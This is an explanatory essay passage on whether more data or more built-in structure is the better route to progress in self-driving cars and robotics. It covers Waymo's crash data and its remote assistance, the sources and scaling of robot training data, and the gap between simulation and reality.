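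The gap is too big for chance to explain. Some of it may reflect differences in driving conditions, because the human mileage figures aren't detailed enough to adjust for the time of day. Unreported crashes may also be more common in some cities than in others. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures don't show how safe the cars would be during a winter in Minneapolis. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. That is the right standard for judging whether Waymo makes these streets safer, but a low one for a careful driver deciding whether to switch.

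Waymo's mileage almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The mileage also combines several versions of the software. The evidence on injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence on deaths.

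### What Waymo says it learned

Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, draws ten lessons from this driving, and several concern the choice between more data and more built-in structure. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They also use detailed maps as a kind of memory, which helps in poor visibility and lets the computer focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. A second AI system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

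But Waymo also relies heavily on learning. It has replaced many small programs, such as separate ones for pedestrians and traffic lights, with a few large models that learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". A version of Google's Gemini model helps with scenes outside the usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It is too slow to steer, so faster models do that. Engineers also test the cars over tens of billions of simulated miles.

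Waymo's safety record is good evidence that this combination works, but it can't show which parts are necessary. Waymo's fleet can't establish Thirumalai's claim that the data now make it clear that cameras alone aren't enough, because it has no cars without lidar to compare with. Nor can the record establish that turning driver assistance into full autonomy is a "false summit", a claim that Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets as a criticism of Tesla. When Waymo published that claim, Tesla already had driverless taxis on the road that it had developed from driver assistance, though it still hasn't shown that they are as safe as Waymo's.

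Thirumalai's last lesson is more persuasive. He argues that nothing replaces miles driven without a human in the car, because people work around problems without noticing. A safety driver who edges forward to let an ambulance through may not think to mention it, and then the developers never learn that the car would have stayed put.

### Smaller areas and help from a distance

Both companies have made the problem smaller by limiting where they drive, so their data have to cover only what happens in their service areas. Suppose Waymo's area in Phoenix contains 5,000 miles of street. Its 92 million miles there would average about 18,000 trips along each street. By comparison, 10 billion miles spread evenly over the roughly 4 million miles of public road in the United States would average 2,500 trips along each road. A company with a hundredth of the mileage can therefore know its own streets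 better, including details such as a junction where drivers usually turn from the wrong lane.

Keeping a self-driving system in one area excludes snow and mountain passes, but it can still meet loose horses, burst water mains and power cuts, which can happen in any city. Its performance there also doesn't show how well it would drive elsewhere. Musk once contrasted Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere" with Waymo's city-by-city approach. By July 2026 Tesla was also expanding city by city, often in quieter outlying districts, and its managers cited local rules and operational problems as well as software. The slow expansion therefore doesn't by itself prove that the data was insufficient.

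People handle some of the remaining cases remotely. When a car is unsure, it can stop and ask a person who sees its camera views. The company then needs only enough examples for the car to recognise that something is odd, not enough for it to handle every oddity. For this to work, it must also be safe to stop, the connection must work, somebody must be free to answer, and the answer must be right.

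Waymo's remote staff give the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. Tesla's remote staff can also steer the car. Motorhead found five crashes while a remote operator was driving, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving at the time. A remote operator can rescue a stuck car, but has a narrower view than someone in the driver's seat and may be taking over in a situation that the software found hard.

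### School buses and dark traffic lights

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. By late November 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 cases since August in which a Waymo had illegally passed one. Several happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo issued a recall in the form of another software update.

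The district also tried to help by bringing buses to a car park in December so that Waymo could record their lights and stop signs. Wired later reported that the violations continued in January. The recordings may still have been useful, since a company needs time to retrain and test its software. But they may not have included whatever was causing the violations, because buses in a car park have no children crossing and no oncoming traffic.

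School buses are common, and Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles by then. Its cars also had the rule, since they often did stop. In a similar case in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped and then drove round the front of the bus. The hard part seems to have been recognising that the signal was on and still applied, and a rule against passing can't help a car that gets this wrong. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. More training data for the car could have prevented this only if it had let the car recognise the signals without asking.

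The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when buses pick up and drop off children, which would have solved the problem immediately, but Waymo refused. A district police official observed that 98% of people who get one ticket for passing a bus don't get a second, whereas Waymo kept reoffending. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that the whole fleet quickly learns from one car's mistake, though the comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet counts as one driver and meets far more stopped buses than any person does.

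A different sort of failure occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended the service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so the cars had to wait.

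The cars had the rule and could usually apply it, but the procedure for handling their requests for help couldn't cope when many arrived at once, as happened in the warehouse where new packaging stopped every robot. Ten thousand more recordings of dark traffic lights might have made the cars confident enough to request help less often. But recordings of single dark lights wouldn't have revealed the queue, which forms only when hundreds of cars need help together. Waymo responded by giving the cars current information about power cuts and changing the procedure so that they could proceed more decisively.

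In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The evidence so far is three links to videos, and NHTSA hasn't decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is right, the rarity of school zones is unlikely to be the reason, since cars pass through them every day. A company could enter the speed limits and the hours they apply in a map, or its cars could learn to read the signs.

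### Why the two companies don't settle the argument

Comparing Tesla with Waymo is a poor test of whether more data or more structure works better, because the companies differ in nearly everything else as well. Tesla has dozens of times as many miles, while Waymo has lidar, detailed maps and by far the better-documented safety record. But Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has also worked on driverless operation for much longer, and Tesla has to make its software run on cameras and computers cheap enough for a family car. They drive in different districts, use remote staff differently and publish different figures. Their miles aren't directly comparable either, because most of Tesla's were driven with a person correcting the car.

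Tesla's driverless record is also much smaller than Waymo's. Motorhead mentions one injury crash in Tesla's first 2 million driverless miles. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 80 million miles to one in 360,000. Waymo's rate, about one in 1.5 million, is well inside that range. Even the highest rate in the range is slightly better than the human rate on Waymo's streets, but human drivers probably crash less often in the quieter districts where Tesla operates. Tesla's crash count may also change as reports are completed.

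A fair test would change only the amount of training data and keep the sensors, model design and streets the same. Waymo did something close to this in 2025, when Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues trained models of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic would move and plan the car's path. When data and model size grew together, performance improved as a power law in the computing used for training, and the models also drove better in simulation. More driving data therefore does help, with no sign of a sudden threshold. But under a power law, each equal improvement takes a multiple of the previous effort. The experiment also measured average performance, which rare situations such as a stopped school bus or a citywide power outage barely affect.

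## Can robots be given as much data as language models had?

Carmakers can collect driving data from their customers, but robot makers can't yet do the same because hardly anyone owns a robot that can load a dishwasher. They also have no existing source of data comparable to the internet.

### What a training example contains

In a typical example from *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images and the robot's position. During training, the model sees one moment of the recording and predicts what the robot did next. A language model learns in much the same way, but it can train on any web page because the next word is already there. A video of someone folding a shirt doesn't contain the motor commands a robot would need to do the same.

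A robot needs many of these commands. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes the Physical Intelligence model from the hidden-block experiment. Its robots have two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. The model sets 18 or 19 values 50 times a second, which is more than 3 million numbers an hour. Until recently, almost nobody had a reason to keep records of these commands. Factories have thousands of robots, but the robots mostly repeat the same few movements, and their owners save little of the data.

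### Where the 100,000 years come from

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about another 100,000 years.

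The first number is about right. A large language model's training set in 2024 had roughly ten trillion tokens, or about 8 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need 61,000 years to finish, plus extra time for the images. But GPT-3, which impressed people in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. Reading those would take only about 1,800 years, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which language model robots are supposed to match.

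The projection is much weaker because it assumes that collection never speeds up. One million hours is about 114 years, and several companies now say they have that much. Goldberg's 100,000 years come to 877 million hours, which would take nearly 900 years to collect at a million hours a year. If the total started at a million hours and grew fivefold every year, it would reach 877 million in a little over four years.

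Hours are also a poor unit for comparing text with movement. In an hour, our reader covers about 19,000 tokens, while the $\pi_{0.5}$ robot carries out commands containing 3 million numbers. If we count each number as equal to one token, about 5 million hours of movement would match 100,000 years of reading. That overstates the robot's data, because an arm hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second and most of the numbers nearly repeat the ones before. Matching the text would therefore take 877 million hours of movement or about 5 million, depending on the unit, and neither figure is an estimate of what a robot needs. A 20-year-old can handle most things in a house after only about 117,000 waking hours.

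The value of an hour of data also depends on what happens in it. 彭湃, a co-founder of a Chinese robot company, said that 100 kilometres on an empty road may teach a model almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction can reveal a disagreement between its laser and camera systems. He also said that many claims about how many hours robots need are just conversions from language models' token counts, which nobody can yet confirm or refute. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Robot Data Factory* that the shortage is of well-measured experience linking what a robot sensed and did to what happened next, rather than of data volume. On this view, a failed attempt can be valuable if the recording shows why it failed. They are building a facility to produce such records but haven't yet tested how much the records improve learning.

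### Four ways to record movement

Teleoperation gives the closest match to what a robot has to do, since the robot itself made every recorded movement. It is also slow. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 people needed 12 months to collect DROID, a well-known robot dataset with 350 hours from 564 scenes. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so delicate work suffers. The equipment has become much cheaper, and the essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* notes that a mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. But each robot still needs an operator. Goldberg complains that eight hours of this work produce only eight hours of data, and a manager at one technology company told 彭 that often only one of the eight is usable.

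A person can record a task without a robot by doing it with a hand-held gripper. A camera on the gripper films the scene, and software works out the gripper's movements from the video. The person can collect data in a different kitchen every hour. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that about 90% of the data recorded this way was usable, although the software may lose track of the gripper in front of blank surfaces. The recordings don't include the robot's arm, which may be unable to reach everywhere a human arm can, and they don't cover tasks that need more than two fingers.

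Cameras on people's heads are cheaper still. For HubEgo-100K, 12,227 people recorded 10,124 hours of video with phones on their heads while they laid bricks, sewed clothes or repaired engines. People also work faster with their own hands than by teleoperating a robot. In one experiment that Amirian and colleagues cite, an hour yielded 1,400 human demonstrations but only 135 by teleoperation. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot trained on 30 minutes of human video succeeded at serving bread 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the same model trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation, but this is only one fairly simple task. Video also doesn't record the forces in the joints, the sense of touch or the limits of a particular robot's motors, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

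Internet video costs almost nothing and exists in huge amounts. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years, a third of the language models' total. But recovering precise 3D movements from flat video is very hard, and Goldberg thought in 2025 that the errors made such data unreliable for robots. Even first-person video needs a lot of sorting. Amirian and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Long and colleagues with Ego4D, a collection of videos of people's daily activities. Adding the raw clips to robot data made a robot model worse. When the team kept only the 975 of 3,976 hours with a steady camera and visible hands, the clips helped, but only by a percentage point or two.

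### The rush to a million hours

Most of the growth in 2026 has come from recording people. Maniformer, the company behind the hidden-block experiment, told 彭 that it had collected a million hours of data without using robots. Nearly half came from head-mounted devices that filmed bare hands, 350,000 hours from cameras on people's hands and wrists, and almost 150,000 from grippers. NVIDIA's Human-1M dataset also has a million hours, a tenth of which NVIDIA has released. The Chinese retailer JD.com wants to collect more than 10 million hours within two years.

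Koetsier (2026), in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, reports that the humanoid robot maker Figure has committed a billion dollars to Index, a programme to gather 16 million videos from around the world. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers and aims to build a million-hour dataset, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*.

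Robot models have trained on much less data. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) gives figures for $\pi_0$ (the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$), NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7, and Riemann-1.0, which comes from a Chinese company that wants to reach a million hours of data by the end of 2026.

| Data | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 0.04 |
| Robot data for $\pi_0$ | over 10,000 | over 1.1 |
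| Robot, human and simulated data for GR00T 1.7 | about 40,000 | 4.6 |
| Data for Riemann-1.0 | 232,000 | 26 |
| Maniformer's recordings of people | 1 million | 114 |
| JD.com's target | over 10 million | over 1,140 |
| Goldberg's estimate for vision-language models | 877 million | 100,000 |

JD.com's target is in the same range as the time it would take to read GPT-3's training text. But Goldberg's "one year" referred to recordings of robots that include their motor positions, while the million-hour collections are mostly recordings of people. Robot data remain much scarcer. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) estimates the world's stock of usable, high-quality robot data at a few hundred thousand hours.

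Much of the new data is also of little use. Maniformer's chairman confirmed to 彭 that a buyer of a million hours had found only 10–20% usable, which leaves 11 to 23 years of recordings. According to the chairman, many suppliers record whatever suits them before asking what robot makers need. The market is full of indoor clips of bare hands, especially folding clothes, and some sellers resell data cheaply after the first sale. Maniformer competes with these suppliers, so its chairman has a reason to criticise them, but robot makers also told Yicai Global that data quality was uneven.

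Some faults in robot data don't show in the footage. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes a robot that failed all 30 trials when its joint sensors were aligned differently from those used for the recordings. A mixture of recordings with different alignments was still usable if some of them matched the robot being tested. The success rate was 67% with matching recordings in the mixture and 27% without them. A buyer who doesn't know how the supplier calibrated its robots can't tell which recordings match.

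A large data collection centre in Beijing's Shougang Park has stopped operating. It opened in March 2025 with 100 robots and ten mock settings, including car assembly and shops, and was meant to trade more than a million recordings a year. Its operator says it is refitting the site for other techniques. The manager who spoke to 彭 thinks such centres are too tidy, because in a real workplace the sunlight moves and people walk past. The closure shows that this centre's plan failed, but teleoperation may still be worthwhile where each recording fills a known gap in the data.

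Cost alone probably wouldn't stop anyone from collecting 877 million hours of recordings. At $10 an hour, the total would be about $8.8 billion, and 440,000 people working full-time could do it in a year. Venture investors put more than that into humanoid start-ups in one year, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If only 10–20% of the hours were usable, though, the cost would rise to $44–88 billion. Spending that much would make sense only if more hours kept making robots better.

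### More hours or more homes?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tested how a robot's performance on a single task changes with more data. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. For two of the tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad, they gathered about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, trained models on different portions of the data, and tested them in eight new places. Scores rose roughly as a power law in the number of places, but more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With a different object in each place, about 50 demonstrations per place were enough.

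Amirian and colleagues quote scores for pouring water that rose from 0.14 with one training place to 0.74 with sixteen, using one object per place. Using four objects in each of the sixteen places gave 0.73, so the extra objects did not raise the score. This makes sense because, after fifty demonstrations in a kitchen, another one shows the same table and light and adds little about other kitchens.

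The team then had four people spend one afternoon collecting demonstrations of two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in many places. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. That is impressive for an afternoon's work, but a robot that handled 50 objects a day at this success rate would still fail about five times a day. With power-law returns, cutting the failure rate much further would take demonstrations from many more places.

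The $\pi_{0.5}$ team tested the effect of variety in homes more directly. It trained models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, using the same number of different samples for each model. The robots then had to put dishes in the sink, pack a drawer, collect laundry and make a bed in unfamiliar rooms. Results generally improved with the number of places. The model trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test rooms.

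The mobile robots' recordings from about 100 homes came to only 400 hours. But the model also learned from web images, laboratory robots and fixed arms in other homes, and did much worse without these sources. Physical Intelligence reports that when it trained the model without the fixed arms' recordings, the robot went for the requested object 66% of the time instead of 86%, even with familiar types of object. So 400 hours were enough only because the other data already contained much of what the robot needed.

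The best evidence on human video comes from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of mostly head-camera video, using software to estimate hand movements. Each model then learned five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid with a syringe, from 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the hours of video increased. The models improved even though the estimates of hand movement were noisy, so Goldberg was too pessimistic about noisy video, at least from head cameras.

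Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted hand movements in new videos. The error $L$ followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

almost exactly, where $D$ is the amount of video. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but then the error would be negative beyond about 3,000 hours, so the unit must be thousands of hours. Each doubling lowers the error by about 0.002. An error can't go below zero, and this line would get there at roughly 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before JD.com's target at the latest if the rounded coefficients are close.

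Other experiments support this. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed and increased the human video in four steps from nothing to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step. *Motus2* (2026) found that prediction error fell steadily as the data increased from 2,000 to 20,000 hours, and *$\lambda_0$* (2026) found a similar trend for humanoid robots. However, Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error closely tracked real performance, while the team that tested grippers in 32 places found that it often didn't, so these last two results should be read with some caution.

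None of these human-video results shows that more hours help without more variety. Zheng and colleagues' collection covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, and a twentieth of the footage would normally contain far fewer of each. Separating the two effects would require comparing, for example, 10,000 hours from 100 workshops with 10,000 hours from 10,000 workshops. Long and colleagues ran a similar test with 200,000 short clips and found no consistent benefit from more varied scenes, objects or actions alone. Amirian and colleagues report this result even though they promote their own dataset for its variety.

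For a known task in an unfamiliar place, variety matters more than volume. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found in simulation that more demonstrations of a single task often failed to raise success and sometimes lowered it. In RT-1, an earlier Google experiment that Amirian and colleagues cite, removing a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3% of the data, hurt performance in new situations as much as removing up to 49% of the data. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), training on more objects helped a prosthetic hand grasp unfamiliar ones, but the gains shrank after about 75 objects.

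Variety in how people do the task can make the robot perform worse. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which 300 demonstrations by six people of mixed skill produced a worse robot than 200 by one experienced person. The Maniformer team found that a robot trained mostly on roundabout movements worked 29% more slowly. It therefore seems best to record competent people in as many different places as possible.

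Human video hasn't removed the need for robot data either. Zheng and colleagues added a middle stage of training on about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots, doing similar tasks at matching tables. A robot could then fold a shirt with 88% success after training on one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models trained without the large video collection, or without the middle stage, failed. Four hours is very little robot data, but it has to come from the robot that will do the work, or one like it.

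A robot would need less varied training data if it could combine skills it already has. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes $\pi_{0.7}$, a later model that its makers say shows early signs of this ability. The ability would matter a great deal in homes, because even 15,000 kitchens and workshops can't contain every combination of task, tool and mess.

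### Will data solve robotics?

ICRA, a large robotics conference, ended in May 2025 with a public debate in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Goldberg moderated, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published the arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Science Robotics, 2025).

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data in a debate on the future of robotics. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said that physics gives clean models under controlled conditions, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. Nobody can write equations for folding every garment, so a robot has to learn from experience. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes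 in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Both also noted that people built sailing ships and engines long before they understood the science behind them.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", which is a serious worry when a mistake can injure someone. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Park argued that physics and biology supply principles of motion and force that data alone don't fully capture. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine mathematical models with data, and gave examples of robots that struggled with unusual cases that a model including some physics could anticipate.

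Billard's argument from scarcity is somewhat weaker now, because recordings of people have become plentiful, and Zheng and colleagues have shown that they help robots with delicate tasks. Data on touch and force are still scarce, however, and a robot needs them to pick up an egg without breaking it. Kaelbling's objection would still apply even if data were unlimited, because no one can predict from a million successful recordings when the next failure will come. On the other side, Tedrake's apple slicer shows that a robot can learn to recover from errors without a rule for each one, but it doesn't show how often the robot still fails.

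The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Rus and Tedrake mostly explained how robots will gain new abilities, while Kaelbling asked why anyone should trust the robots. Tedrake himself concluded that robotics will probably need both data and models and may take decades. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, written by someone who used to favour planning and separate modules, concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually". It also predicts that human demonstrations will run out and that robots will then have to improve through their own practice.

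### Let working robots collect the data

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. He would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which engineers split a problem into parts, such as planning a path or filtering out faulty sensor readings, and solve each with methods they can test separately. A robot built this way can become reliable enough to do one job profitably. It then records data as it works, at no extra labour cost, and its makers use the data to improve it and teach it related jobs.

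His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages in postal centres and warehouses. In four years they recorded 22 years of robot data while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about 193,000 hours, at 520 packages an hour. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. If they drop three an hour, they fail on about 0.6% of packages, much less than the 10% in the towel and charger tests, though the task is narrower. Ambi has since used the data to help its machines learn to stack packages, which takes quite different movements from sorting.

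By Goldberg's arithmetic, this approach could quickly close the gap in hours of data. Ten thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. But the task and the building hardly change, even though the parcels do, so the robots could end up with a vast amount of data on sorting and none on cooking. The plan depends on robots moving from each job to a similar one, and a single step from sorting to stacking is weak evidence that they can get from warehouses to kitchens this way.

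Companies that rely more on learning have a similar plan. A co-founder of the Chinese firm Robotera told Yicai Global that its robots need to reach about 70 points out of 100 before customers will let them into a workplace, and can get to 90 or more by working there. He said the company's first parcel-handling robots took several months to improve, and he expects later ones to need only weeks. He gave no measurements of how much the robots improved.

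Goldberg agrees with Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that learn from data eventually beat hand-built ones, and he expects learned models to produce general-purpose robots. He disagrees with the enthusiasts about how long this will take, and doubts that investors will wait.

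## Can simulation supply the missing cases?

Goldberg's plan needs customers who will pay for robots that can do only one job. Simulated robots can practise without customers, day and night, and do no damage when they fail. Developers can also repeat a rare event, such as meeting a horse in fog, as often as they like. They use two kinds of simulator. A physics engine calculates what happens next from equations that people have written, while a world model predicts it from patterns learned from recordings.

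### Calculated worlds and learned worlds

A physics engine keeps a list of every object's position, speed, weight and other properties, and updates the list in small steps of time. For a block sliding across a table, each step of length $\Delta t$ changes the speed $v$ to

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \mu g\,\Delta t,$$

where $\mu$ measures the friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, until the block stops. The engine also draws what the robot's cameras would see. Because the exact position of everything is on the list, ordinary planning software can work out how to pick up the block. The engine then records the images together with the motor commands. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million demonstrations that planning software produced in this way.

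Robots can also learn in a physics engine by trial and error. Modern engines can run thousands of robots at once, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026). At real-time speed, 4,000 simulated robots would gather about a million hours of practice in ten days.

A world model takes the latest camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that are likely to follow, without using a list of objects and weights. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots so that the robot's planned positions steered the video. The policy under test receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and the world model then generates the result. Developers don't have to write equations for cloth or water, but the video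 isn't guaranteed to obey the laws of motion.

Replaying a recording would be cheaper than using either kind of simulator, but as Waymo points out, the traffic in a replay doesn't respond to what the car does. If the car brakes where the original car didn't, a van behind it will pass straight through it in the replay.

### Where simulators go wrong

If a robot pushes the block at one metre a second and then lets go, the block slides $v^2/(2\mu g)$ before it stops, according to the equation above. That is 17 cm if $\mu$ is 0.3 and about 25 cm if it is 0.2. A robot that has practised with the wrong value could push the block off the edge of a real table.

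Wrong values are only part of the simulation-to-reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that engines simplify or leave out:

- Real surfaces deform under pressure and switch between sticking and slipping, but engines often treat contact as a few rigid points to save time.
- Motors respond late, gears have some play, and a battery delivers less power as it drains.
- Depth cameras have blind spots at the edges of objects, and the laser light from lidar reflects differently off different materials.
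- Simulated people usually follow simple set patterns, whereas real people can behave irrationally.

Liquids and soft objects are especially hard to simulate. 张衡, a founder of the simulation company Motphys, told 彭 that engines now simulate rigid robot arms fairly well but are still inaccurate for poured water, towels and clothes. Because he sells simulators, this admission is more credible than his prediction that real-robot data will make up a shrinking share of the data robots need.

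A policy that learns by trial and error can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator lets a gripper hold a cup by one corner, the policy may learn that grip because it earns the reward, and the robot will then drop real cups.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, the difference in a policy's results between the two. A simulator can be wrong in ways that don't affect the task. For example, if a robot pushes a block against a raised edge that stops it, an error in how far the simulated block would otherwise slide hardly matters.

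### Measure, vary or add real data

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system. If a real block leaves the gripper at one metre a second and slides 25 cm before stopping, its coefficient of friction with the surface must be about 0.2. Engineers also measure weights, delays and motor strength. Where the equations are too simple, they can train a small neural network to correct the simulator's predictions, as one team did for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones.

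Another remedy, domain randomisation, gives every practice run different friction, weights, lighting and delays, because nobody knows their exact real values. A robot that copes with friction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 should cope with a real table at 0.2, even if nobody has measured it. This works only if the real value lies within the range, and a very wide range may teach the robot to be more cautious than any real table requires. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using ranges that widened automatically as the hand got better.

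Developers can also mix some real recordings into the training data. Aljalbout and colleagues cite several projects in which this worked better than simulated data alone.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares three ways of randomising, the last of which uses a large pretrained model to tune the settings:

| Randomisation | Pick and place, simulated | Pick and place, real | Stacking, simulated | Stacking, real |
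|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93.2% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Automatic | 94.1% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 65.1% |
| Tuned by a pretrained model | 96.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |

The three methods' scores on picking and placing differ by less than four points in the simulator but by almost 21 points on the real robot. A developer who saw only the simulated scores would have thought the choice of method hardly mattered. The best system also combined several kinds of sensor, so the tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

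### Why flying came before folding

Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions in races, and four-legged robots trained the same way can cross rough ground. Robots that handle objects took longer to catch up, mainly because contact is hard to simulate. A drone in flight touches nothing, so the simulator mostly has to model the air and the drone itself, which engineers can measure thoroughly. A walking robot touches the ground, but with feet its makers designed, and if a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can usually correct for it.

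A kitchen robot has to handle objects its makers have never measured. Its fingers touch a glass in several places at once, and a small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the glass stays in the hand or slips. The robot also has to find the glass with a camera, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that colour images are harder to simulate well than depth measurements.

Recent results for handling objects are much better. *MolmoB0T* reports 120 real trials per policy, in which robot arms picked up objects and put them down in four rooms. A model trained only in simulation succeeded in 79.2% of trials, compared with 39.2% for Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real data. The paper credits the simulated data, but the model's design evidently mattered too, since a model with the older $\pi_0$ design succeeded in 46.5% of trials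 when trained on that data.

The same team found that more demonstrations helped, while more simulated houses made little difference. In the experiments with real recordings, the number of places mattered most. These results may not conflict, because each simulated house has several rooms, and the real trials for this comparison all took place in one room, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from variety.

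In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to objects and handle them. They photographed the real surroundings with a phone, rebuilt them in a physics engine, and steered the simulated robot through 15 demonstrations of each of three tasks. Software turned these into 4,800 demonstrations by moving the simulated objects. If it placed a box 10 cm further left, it shifted the hand's path by the same amount, and the engine checked whether the new movement still worked. When the robot stopped a little short of a table, the software could move the table instead.

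The real humanoid completed 66.7% of its attempts after training on simulated data alone, compared with 46.7% after training on real demonstrations. But the simulated set had 800 demonstrations per task, and the real set had only 100. Generating demonstrations was just 1.8 times as fast as recording real ones, so the team could have recorded about 440 real demonstrations in the time needed to generate 800. The experiment shows how far simulation can extend 15 demonstrations, but not that a simulated demonstration is as useful as a real one.

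*FetchMan* (2026) reports 73.3% success for a humanoid that walks to an object and grasps it, again without real data. Success depended heavily on which pretrained network processed the camera images. In simulation, the robot succeeded 67% of the time with one network and 42% with another, and with the second it never completed the whole task in the real world. In *Skill2Real* (2026), an AI agent writes handling skills as computer code, tests them in simulators and keeps the ones that work. Across four tasks, these skills raised the average share of a task that a real arm completed from 27.5% to 78.75%.

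Robots trained in simulation still often fail at tasks that involve harder kinds of contact. The *MolmoB0T* robot grasped a door handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five simulation-trained policies had an average success rate of 25% on four real tasks. It put a banana on a plate in four of ten attempts, poured successfully in three, and hung a mug on a rack in one.

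### Making rare events common without distorting the answer

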